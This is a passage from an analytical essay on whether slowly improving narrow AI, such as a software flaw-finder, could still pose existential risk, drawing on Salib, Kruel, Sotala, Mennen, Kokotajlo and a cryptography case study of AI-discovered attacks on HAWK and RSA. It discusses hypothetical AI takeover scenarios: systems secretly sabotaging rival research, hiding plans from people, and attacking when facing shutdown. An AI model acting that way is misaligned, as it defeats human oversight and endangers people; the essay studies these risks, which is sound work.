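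Current practice is some evidence against this. GPT-4 could already explain the danger when Salib was writing, and newer models now do much of the work on their successors at OpenAI, so an AI can evidently explain the danger and still do the work. Salib could reply that later models, unlike today's, will have stable goals of their own to protect. But by then people may have automated most AI research with systems that had no reason to refuse.

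Salib also considers whether competition would overcome an AI's reluctance, as it seems to have done for AI companies and countries. He thinks AI systems might cooperate more easily than people, for instance by letting each other inspect their code. They might even stop people from building better AI by corrupting research data or adding bugs to software. Salib presents this as a way AI could save humanity from superintelligence, but people would already have lost control of systems that secretly sabotaged their research. And if the AI systems learned to secure their successors' goals before people did, they could resume improving themselves to pursue goals that people didn't share.

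The argument applies only to an AI that has goals and understands that a successor might not share them. Salib acknowledges that people could improve AI with narrow tools that lack this understanding, and calls this a serious danger. A program that finds flaws or one that tunes training code could be such a tool. It would have no reason to refuse to help with its replacement, so only the people using it could decide to slow down.

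## The argument that slow improvement is safe, premise by premise

A flaw-finding tool that can't object to its own improvement is only as safe as people make it. The case for not worrying is that slow improvement gives them plenty of time. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A catastrophe would require a capability far above today's level.
2. At the system's pace, reaching that level takes many years.
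3. People can see the danger coming.
4. They respond before it arrives.
5. Their response is enough.

If all five premises are true, the system is not an existential risk. The flaw-finder that doubles its skill every five years seems to satisfy them, since it needs 16.6 years for the tenfold gain that would make it dangerous. In some fields a small advantage might be enough to make a system dangerous, and improvement might suddenly speed up. But even if neither happens, the conclusion depends on what people notice and do during those years.

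Several of the premises come from Kruel. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gives reasons to expect a slow approach to an intelligence explosion, one that people would notice. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* adds that people could use the time to learn from small mistakes or work out how to make AI friendly.

### Multiplying the premises

Kruel's main argument in 2012 was that the probability of an intelligence explosion is the probability that five conditions all hold. Dangerous self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of creating general AI, and people must develop such AI quickly. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

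A commenter replied that some of the conditions aren't necessary, so the calculation gives a lower bound at best. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so those three conditions should count only once, which raises the figure to 12.5 percent. An explosion could also follow decades of slow human research, and dropping the condition that people develop general AI quickly raises the figure to 25 percent. The condition about the default result is also too strong, because one exceptional project would be enough. The even odds for each condition are arbitrary, but dividing the same worry into different conditions can change the answer eightfold.

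The argument for safety has the same weakness. If each of its five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. This is a lower bound on the chance that humanity survives, because we could also survive if a premise fails. For example, people might respond far too late to a system that nobody ever misuses. Kruel's product was likewise a lower bound on the chance of an explosion, and we can't learn much from either number until we examine the premises.

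### Gathering resources slowly

Kruel's best reason to expect slow improvement is that intelligence alone doesn't build anything. Without advanced nanotechnology, an AI that wanted better chips would have to buy shares in chip makers, persuade people to build factories and wait for them to do it. It couldn't speed this up by improving itself, because it would need the chips first. Kruel also imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome with machine guns, and predicted that the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition.

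One commenter replied that an AI would differ from the visitors because the industrial civilisation it needs already exists. Another said that a fast enough AI could do centuries' worth of thinking before people had finished discussing it. A third answered that changes in the physical world would still take just as long.

All of this applies much better to some capabilities than to others. An AI that needs an army of robots has to get factories to make them, and people would probably ask questions. An AI that breaks into power grids needs only some computers and a network connection, because its targets are already online. Kruel's argument therefore gives little reason to feel safe from the flaw-finder, which is limited only by how slowly its skill improves.

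### Seeing it coming

Kruel thought that an AI's makers would notice any plan to take over the world, since they could inspect its algorithms. The commenter who had objected to the probabilities called this naive. People can read a program and still miss what it will do, and programmers have held a contest for writing innocent-looking code that misbehaves. Today's AI is even harder to inspect, because developers don't write its rules but train it, which produces billions of numbers.

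A narrow skill is easier to watch than a hidden plan, because people can test it. Factoring is close to an ideal example. In December 2009, a team factored a 768-bit number. The team's paper, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *768-bit RSA key factored*, estimated that factoring a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder and that an academic team could well do it within a decade. McPherrin (2026), writing in September in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, still knew of nobody who had factored one, though a government might be able to. People who relied on 1024-bit keys had a public warning with a rough date, and the danger came later than the warning suggested.

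The warning about HAWK was much harder to interpret. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is holding for schemes that can resist quantum computers. In 2024, a team broke one of the assumptions behind HAWK's security, and the designers revised that assumption. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the underlying mathematics could halve HAWK's bits of security. They didn't know of such a symmetry, and they took their work as grounds for confidence in the revised assumption.

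According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found the symmetry, and an attack that uses it, in about 60 hours. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

An attack on a scheme with n bits of security takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so halving the bits makes the attack vastly faster. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of more than four trillion. If attackers' computing power doubled every year, they would need 42 years to gain as much from faster machines. Nobody can carry out even the improved attack today. Van Gent, whom Leiden University (2026) interviewed afterwards, thinks only one modest step had been missing. Before the discovery, nobody could have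 told from the speed of the best known attack how close that step was.

Tests of the AI itself can mislead too. When Anthropic asked the same model to improve on attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, it concluded in its first runs that there was nothing to find. A researcher told it that models give up too easily on such problems and kept pushing it to try new ideas. Within about a week, it had found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The attack still requires far too many resources to be practical, but a tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't improve on earlier attacks.

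Slow improvement, with several years between real gains, gives testers time to try many ways of drawing out what a system can do. With a new model every few weeks, they may still be learning how to test one when the next arrives. But more testing would not necessarily reveal how a system will behave once it is much more capable, particularly if it has a reason to hide its aims until then.

Gradual change can also make people less careful. Physicists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested one, and CERN reviewed whether its particle collider could produce anything dangerous before switching it on. Both projects had an obvious time to check for danger. The flaw-finder might instead reach its tenfold gain through ten upgrades of 26 percent each, none of which would seem to call for a review. If each of a hundred small changes carries an independent 1 percent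 chance of disaster, the total chance is 63 percent, yet a reviewer who approves any change with a risk below 2 percent would approve all of them.

Gradual improvement does still give useful warning, provided that somebody keeps a long-term record of the changes and has the authority to act on it. Engineers who change a system a little at a time know what the previous version did, so they are more likely to notice when something is wrong. They can also compare each version with a fixed starting point and add up the risks, which would show a reviewer the tenfold gain building up.

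The people who see the warning may not be the ones who need it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models in recent months, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Keeping the details private makes sense because publishing them could help attackers, but it also means that a bank or a hospital began its response months after the companies knew, and without knowing exactly what is wrong.

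### How long responses take

HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition on 29 July 2026, one day after Anthropic published the attack. Anthropic had told them about it privately in June, so they had between four and eight weeks to respond. They confirmed that the attack worked and concluded that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the size of the keys, would make HAWK uncompetitive. More importantly, nobody was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace any devices.

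Removing 1024-bit RSA keys from working systems has taken much longer. NIST guidance from March 2007, cited on Mozilla's wiki, accepted such keys only until the end of 2010. By July 2009, NIST was reconsidering the deadline. It wrote in a discussion paper, *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes*, that "this is not so easily done." Signatures on documents, identity cards and software all worked differently, and new products had to keep communicating with old ones. NIST proposed to end some uses in 2010, allow others until the end of 2013 and let some existing equipment continue for the foreseeable future.

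NIST published official transition guidance, *SP 800-131A* (2011), in January of that year. The blog post *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces a NIST timetable that lists 1024-bit RSA as deprecated from 2011 and disallowed from 2014, except for handling data already protected with it.

Some of this worked. Mozilla set 31 December 2013 as its end date for 1024-bit keys, and McPherrin notes that the system of website certificates abandoned them more than a decade ago. Other systems kept them for longer. According to ITPro's *Microsoft deprecates 1024-bit Windows RSA keys*, Microsoft announced only in 2024 that it would drop them from Windows, and justified this by pointing out that standards bodies had disallowed them in 2013. In the mailing-list discussion *FATT Chance* in June 2026, Simon Josefsson said that people still use them in, for example, DNSSEC, which protects the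 records that turn website names into network addresses.

| Weak cryptography | Warning | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, not yet in use | private notice, June 2026 | designers withdrew it, July 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| 512-bit certificates in the Netscape browser | researchers factored a 512-bit number, 1999 | Netscape removed them, 2002 | about 3 years |
| 1024-bit RSA on websites | NIST guidance, March 2007 | Mozilla's deadline, end of 2013 | almost 7 years |
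| 1024-bit RSA in Windows | NIST guidance, March 2007 | Microsoft's announcement, 2024 | about 17 years |
| 1024-bit RSA in DNSSEC | NIST guidance, March 2007 | still incomplete, June 2026 | more than 19 years |

The flaw-finder's 16.6 years would be more than enough time for a change like the one on websites, but too little for one like the change in DNSSEC. The technical fix in both cases was a longer key. Websites changed faster because a few browser makers could reject old certificates for everyone.

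With e-mail, thousands of administrators each had to replace their own keys. heise online's *Emails* describes a study of DKIM, a system that shows whether an e-mail comes from its stated sender. Almost half of the keys the researchers examined were 1024 bits or shorter. At the end of 2024, the researchers cracked a 512-bit key on a rented server for about 8 euros and used it to send a forged message. Mail services should have stopped accepting such short keys in 2018, but Yahoo and two others delivered the message.

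None of this has led to a known catastrophe, partly because attacks on 1024-bit keys advanced more slowly than experts had expected in 2009. That supports the argument for safety, since slow progress in attacks gave people more time to respond. But the margin has shrunk this year. Schneier (2026) reports that researchers forged signatures for 1024-bit RSA with 1,380 processor-core years of computing over five months. Their method dates from 2007 and works only on signatures without the usual protective formatting. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two further improvements, one for forging signatures and one for factoring keys. Anyone who still uses these keys has had nineteen years to replace them and may now have to do it quickly.

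An alarming discovery can make people respond faster than they have in the past. NIST's draft timetable, as summarised in AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths*, would allow today's RSA and similar schemes until 2035. After their recent discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of such cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They haven't finished, though, and they have engineers and AI agents that a small waterworks lacks.

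A large number of discoveries could instead leave defenders further behind if the findings are slow to check. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If a model produced one such result every week and a pair of researchers could check one a month, about forty would be unchecked after a year. Some findings are easier to check, because people can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key, as they could with a small version of HAWK.

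### The adaptation buffer

Most people who might misuse a new capability can't do so immediately, because at first only the company with the best model has it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the interval before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

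Toner, an AI policy researcher, notes that the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once required one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep anyone from having the capability would therefore have to watch more and more people. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expected restrictions to become less feasible as the number of developers grew, and called for more work on adapting to the AI that spreads anyway.

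Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers could do so by forecasting it earlier. If researchers forecast a capability a year before it first appears, and freely available models match it six months after it appears, people have eighteen months to prepare. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's own tests showed its models were close to being able to do this.

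In AISI's cyber tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, or about 0.9 to 1.5 doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months. If imitators of the slowly improving flaw-finder trailed it by the same number of doublings, people would have a buffer of roughly four to seven years. That would be about enough time for the change that websites made, but not for the one in DNSSEC.

But the gap might stay at a few months if rivals can copy a finished system quickly, however long the original took to build. Someone who steals the model could close the gap in a day. Toner also warns that someone might find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. And if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, the same engineers and officials have to deal with all of them at once.

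### When competitors don't wait

Even when people have enough time and know what to do, they may not do it. A company could easily stop selling its flaw-finder for two years while power companies replace their equipment, but its customers might go to a competitor, and the power grids would be no safer. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports the same concern about countries, noting that even people who favour regulation admit that licensing AI could harm American companies competing with China.

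This objection is weaker when improvement is slow. A competitor that keeps working through a two-year pause gains an advantage of only about a third if the skill doubles every five years, but about a hundredfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Slow improvement therefore gives people time to respond and also means that developers give up far less by pausing, so an agreement between them should be easier to keep. They would still lose sales, and governments might lose a useful weapon, so competition could prevent a response even when improvement is slow.

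### Whether the response works

People may finish a remedy in time and find that it isn't good enough. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are fairly optimistic that remedies will be adequate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The first internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but nobody restricted access to computers. Companies wrote safer operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Automated tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and they remained freely available because defenders used them too.

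This is a useful precedent for the flaw-finder. If software owners receive each improved version before attackers do, they can find and repair the flaws first. But a company can't repair copies of its software that its customers refuse to update. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the US government has been slow to help. They also note that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology.

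A remedy may also weaken while people are still installing it. HAWK was itself part of the search for defences against quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results about structured lattices, the mathematics behind several replacement schemes that NIST has already approved. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack on those schemes needs a large quantum computer and currently takes vastly more computing power than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. But the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing with the replacement, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one scheme can be quickly exchanged for another. If people follow the last recommendation, the next response could be much faster than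 the one to 1024-bit RSA.

Governments can choose the wrong remedy as well. The Lawfare article argues that the American government's improvised reviews of new models, with their unclear standards and disputed legal authority, are unlikely to make AI reliably safer. Reviews before release also miss what a company does with a model internally, so a developer could use an unreleased flaw-finding model for years without officials examining it.

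Slow improvement gives people time to correct such mistakes, which is probably the most valuable part of Kruel's argument. Suppose that each attempt to fix one takes two years and has a 50 percent chance of working. In 16.6 years, people could make eight attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be over 99 percent. If each attempt took twelve years, they would have time for only one, and the chance would be 50 percent. If the skill doubled every 3.6 months, they couldn't complete even one two-year attempt.

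The figure of 99 percent is too high if the attempts fail for a shared reason, such as a government that never provides enough money. People can also try another remedy only if they find out that the last one failed and the failure leaves them able to try again. Toner relies on long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals and terrorists, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that is itself trying to take control. In that case, people might not get a second attempt, even if the AI had improved slowly.

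## Whether a small edge in one field could be decisive

The danger from a slow system depends heavily on how large an edge it needs to cause a catastrophe. The case for safety assumes that it would need a capability far above today's. The slow flaw-finder needs 16.6 years to become ten times as good, but if a 25 percent improvement in that one field were enough, it would get there in about nineteen months. Most past replacements of weak cryptography took longer than that.

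### The advantage an attacker needs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the international politics of powerful AI, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Someone can have such an advantage and never use it. An existential catastrophe doesn't strictly require one, since an attacker could kill everyone and destroy itself in the process without ever dominating the world.

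In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argued that an AI with only the skills needed to take over the world would be as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it was hopeless at everything else. Many writers have assumed that a decisive advantage would require superintelligence, but Sotala pointed out that superintelligence matters here only because it is assumed to include those skills. Sotala called them crucial capabilities and gave social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. Strictly, a narrow capability is crucial if a sufficient edge in it could give a decisive strategic advantage by itself. In the published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala expects that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

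Two years earlier, Sotala had argued that a small edge might be enough, since skill at attack only has to overcome the matching defence. In Sotala's example, an AI becomes better at biological attack than people are at biological defence. It devastates society with plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned sites. The scenario involves no intelligence explosion, so it could happen even if self-improvement soon ran into diminishing returns. Sotala noted that ordinary economic growth has often given one attacker a temporary advantage over others.

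"By itself" is a demanding condition, and even Sotala's example doesn't quite meet it. The AI in that example also has moderate skill at logistics and production, can manage the purchase of a factory, and presumably keeps its plans secret.

### How attack and defence compare

A slow attacker's progress has to be measured against the defence. Suppose that attack and defence start level and attack skill doubles every five years. If defence doubles every D years, with D longer than five, the ratio of attack to defence doubles every

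1 / (1/5 − 1/D) years

| Doubling time of defence | Time to a 25 percent edge | Time to a tenfold edge |
|---|---|---|
| no improvement | 1.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 10 years | 3.2 years | 33 years |
| 6 years | 9.7 years | about 100 years |
| 5 years | never | never |

An attacker that improves faster than the defenders will gain a 25 percent edge in about a tenth of the time it needs to gain a tenfold one, which gives Sotala's argument its force. But defenders can easily outpace an attacker that improves slowly, and if they improve almost as fast as the attacker, they can delay even the 25 percent edge for a decade.

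Sotala expected a small edge to be enough mainly because attack may be easier than defence, and quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier in support. Attackers adopt new technology sooner, since bureaucracy, law and ethics don't hold them back, and it is easier to destroy something than to protect or repair it. Defenders have to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. In the same passage, Schneier wrote that society mostly wins anyway, because criminals can't do enough damage to bring down the underlying social system.

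The rule that an attacker needs to succeed only once applies better to burglary than to world conquest, which requires winning almost everywhere. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of disabling each of a hundred power grids, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of disabling all of them would be 0.6 percent. But the outcomes may not be independent. If all hundred grids run the same faulty software, one flaw may open them all to attack, and an epidemic spreads from place to place on its own. So a small edge is much more likely to be decisive if the whole world shares a weakness.

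For computer security, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers usually have to complete several steps, each of which may give them away. If an attack has ten steps and defenders have a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, about 11 percent of attempts get through unseen. A criminal who can try thirty times still has a 97 percent chance of getting through at least once. An AI or a state that openly bids for world control probably can't count on thirty attempts, because the first failure would alert everybody.

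The same update describes an American government contest in which an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 61 percent. If the repaired flaws were all among those it found, it left about a fifth of the flaws it found unrepaired. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. When defenders had to keep their services running, the difference between successful break-ins and successful defences was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers. But the two sides in a contest have equal resources, and outside contests a defender such as a hospital may be slow to install even a finished repair.

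Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Medical defences can rarely be deployed as fast as software updates, and they have to be safe for the people who receive them. If any narrow capability fits Sotala's argument, it is probably one in biology, where new results depend on slow experiments and improvement may well take years.

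### An attacker that has to survive

Sotala added two conditions that a purely destructive skill doesn't satisfy. An AI that runs on electricity from human power stations would lose its power supply if it destroyed the people who operate them, unless it could run the stations itself. It therefore needs to be able to rebuild as well as attack. Weapons that harm only their intended targets make this easier. States mostly avoid using engineered diseases against each other because the disease could spread back to their own people. A disease couldn't infect an AI, but it could infect the people whose economy the AI may depend on.

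An AI's goals also affect how capable it has to be. One that cares only about calculating the digits of pi might be willing to remove a threat even if doing so ended civilisation. One that cares about the happiness of people now alive would have to take control without killing many of them, which probably takes more skill. An edge that is large enough for the first AI could therefore be too small for the second.

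In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes how a sceptical team tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human. The team reached a similar list of requirements. The AI would need the goal of killing everyone and control over the physical systems that create the threat. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, but the team still couldn't rule out extinction.

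A system that can only find software flaws fails most of Vermeer's tests. But an existential catastrophe does not require extinction. Permanently losing control to an AI would itself be a lasting loss of humanity's prospects, even if no one died afterwards. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that after such a loss of control, an AI could take as long as it needed to carry out its plans.

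The skills an AI is missing may also become less important over time. A commenter on Sotala's essay observed that infrastructure is increasingly automated, which makes it easier for an AI to survive without people and gives it more to attack. If robots eventually maintain power stations, an AI won't need to learn how to do it. The level of capability at which a narrow AI becomes dangerous can therefore fall even if the AI doesn't improve, and people who monitor only its test scores would see no change.

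An AI might attack before it can survive on its own. Sotala thought that an AI facing imminent shutdown might do so even if it was unsure it could rebuild, since it would otherwise lose everything.

### Ten million deaths

Such an attack could be terrible even if it fell short of world control, so Sotala introduced the weaker notion of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to "pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Catastrophic here means seriously damaging human well-being worldwide and killing at least ten million people.

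This is a more realistic standard for most narrow capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, considers a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such a weapon could give its owner sweeping advantages but would leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. By that standard, the flaw-finder's advantage would be major at most, unless it could also get into the systems that control nuclear weapons. But deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose, and an AI hidden on rented computers might have nothing that others could threaten as they can threaten a state's cities.

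Sotala gave two reasons not to dismiss an advantage that is major but not decisive. Tens of millions of deaths could weaken institutions so badly that they couldn't cope with the next out-of-control AI. An AI might also use a weak advantage early if it expected a rival to act first. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of success today and would have a 20 percent chance next year, but a rival is 80 percent likely to act before then. Waiting gives it only a 4 percent chance, so it does better to act now.

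Slow improvement makes this problem worse in one respect, because an AI with dangerous goals has less to gain from waiting. If another year would raise its chance of success only from 5 to 6 percent, a 20 percent risk of being beaten would make waiting a mistake, since 80 percent of 6 is 4.8. Its attempt would probably fail, but in Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", one system after another fails this way, each doing catastrophic damage before people contain it.

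### Which skill comes first

Sotala showed that an AI could in principle gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) argued that whether this happens depends on which abilities AI develops first. An explosion begins once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while a decisive advantage requires AI to be sufficiently better than humanity at achieving its goals in the world. If AI masters research first, the explosion comes first and the advantage soon follows, but if it masters taking power first, it can gain the advantage without an explosion.

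Mennen thought people usually assumed that AI would become good at improving itself before it could take over the world, and offered only a plausibility argument for the reverse order. Some tasks are far harder for AI than for people, and in 2017 AI could not program AI well. There was no strong reason to believe that taking over the world would be even harder. A moderately superhuman AI might spot a vulnerability that no human would think of, or design machines that could outcompete people, if it could get the materials.

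Nine years later, the first half of that argument looks much weaker. AI agents already do much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation, so building AI has not proved especially hard for AI. AI has also advanced quickly at breaking into computer networks, but that is only one part of taking power, and much of the rest involves persuasion, logistics and physical machinery. General-purpose models are now more likely to master AI research before they are able to take power. The slow flaw-finder is an exception because, by definition, it doesn't build AI, so any advantage it gains has to come without an intelligence explosion.

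Mennen conceded that an advantage of this kind would be less worrying in several ways. The AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so its lead would be less decisive and any attempt to exploit it more likely to fail. Containing the AI might work, whereas Mennen thought it almost hopeless to contain one that had been through an intelligence explosion. People would also have more warning. And since the process would be slower, several AIs might gain an advantage over humans without gaining one over each other.

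A commenter added that people facing such an AI would have narrow AI of their own to help with strategy. To beat the combination, the AI would have to be considerably better than either people or their tools alone. This is a good reply to the claim that a small edge over unaided humans is enough. It is weaker if the people whose systems are under attack don't have such tools or can't act on what the tools find.

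Sotala's and Mennen's views are broadly compatible. A small edge can be enough if all other conditions favour the attacker, but Mennen argues that an attacker with only a small edge depends much more on those conditions.

### Distance to endgame

In 2012, a forum user called Kyre used chess to illustrate that dependence in *Intelligence risk and distance to endgame*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would certainly beat Kyre in an ordinary game. But Kyre would almost certainly win if Deep Blue had only a king and Kyre had a king and a rook. In the same way, an AI could be hostile and far more intelligent than people, yet harmless because of its starting position.

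One reply proposed a different game. The board is 10,000 squares on each side, players have little time for each move, and the rules are too complicated for any human to remember them all. The human starts with 80,000 pieces and Deep Blue with five. Five turns later, the human has 79,999 and Deep Blue has 13, because it has used moves that duplicate pieces, including one move the human didn't know existed. The human still feels confident. If Deep Blue's pieces kept multiplying at that rate, it would have as many as the human in about 46 more turns.

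Chess supports both sides. No amount of skill can save a lone king against a competent opponent with a king and a rook. When the disadvantage is smaller, however, skill makes up for more than most players expect. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that in recent matches Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost to versions of the program Leela by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. A match in which Leela started without a queen ended in a draw.

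In a later test, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess* (2026), Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. By the usual piece values, Leela started with 30 points against 36, yet it scored over 86 percent in the first 300 or so games against players of international master strength or above, with about three minutes a side. The results were so lopsided that the organiser gave the humans slightly more time, a small example of how an advantage in resources is worth more to people who have time to use it.

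Leela only plays chess, but it can overcome a bad position because its skill covers every move that the rules allow. In a real conflict, people can act outside the AI's field by disconnecting a network, arresting a programmer or running a waterworks by hand. An AI that only finds software flaws is more like a player on the huge board who knows one kind of move perfectly and none of the others. The reply to Kyre works because Deep Blue knows all the rules, including the moves that turn five pieces into thirteen, so the thought experiment mostly favours the humans when the AI is strong at only one thing.

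There are two exceptions. The AI's one skill may be duplicating what it has, such as by making money or copying itself onto other machines, so it can improve a bad starting position. Or people may give it a good position. Sotala imagines Google following the recommendations of an AI that is officially just a strategic adviser. Google grows more powerful, and code written by the AI secretly sabotages competing projects. The AI never has to escape or build anything, because Google carries out its plans.

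### How far ahead a slow leader can get

A company's or country's position relative to its rivals matters for the same reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. Gradual progress would seem to rule out such a decisive lead, since rivals would never be far behind.

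Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, while accepting Christiano's comparison of a gradual takeoff to a much faster Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argued that during the last few centuries, a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that size are common in technology, and an AI company could keep its discoveries secret for a few years more easily than a whole economy could. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a gradual takeoff would leave one project able to take over.

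The historical premise is hard to test, because no country has ever had a thirty-year lead over the entire world, and Kokotajlo admitted to not being a historian. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that a different step in the original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose researchers find 100 useful ideas a year and the leading project has 300 that nobody else has, so its rivals are three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. It could get them if every project worked alone and shared nothing, because its larger stock of ideas would let it discover more. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between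 them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

A gradual takeoff therefore tends to erase leads measured in time as it speeds up, and Kokotajlo concluded that the argument now supported nearly the opposite of its original conclusion. But Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was likely if one company did about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company might gain control of a government through lobbying and other influence, so it wouldn't have to defeat one in war.

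The correction matters less for a narrow capability than for AI as a whole. A commenter on the review distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. One company could easily do 30 percent of the world's research on a narrow skill if few others were working on it. But a neglected field also has plenty of easy discoveries left for latecomers. The factoring record Cognition set in September lasted sixteen days.

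Slow improvement keeps leads small. If a skill doubles every five years, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has a system only 7 percent better at that skill. The company could gain a decisive advantage only if a 7 percent edge were enough or if its rivals stayed behind for many years.

Rivals have several ways to keep a small lead from becoming decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being one step ahead in capability would give anyone control over a rival. It may take a gap of fifteen steps, and gaps that wide are hard to open. Competitors can train models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. The paper puts AI companies' security at around level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 means security against the most capable states. A government that saw a decisive advantage coming might sabotage the project or bomb its data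 centres. They also point out that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, which take time to manufacture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that recent leads in AI seem to have eroded faster than people who talk of an arms race assume.

All this makes a small edge less likely to be decisive if it comes slowly. Theft keeps one project from dominating the others, but it does so by giving more people the capability.

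### People with a narrow tool

In the scenarios so far, the AI has mostly been the attacker, and its missing skills have been the main obstacle. If people use a narrow tool, they supply the missing skills themselves. They choose the target, raise the money, hire staff, lie to inspectors and decide when to act. People did the planning for Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. It did one thing very well but had no goals or general intelligence.

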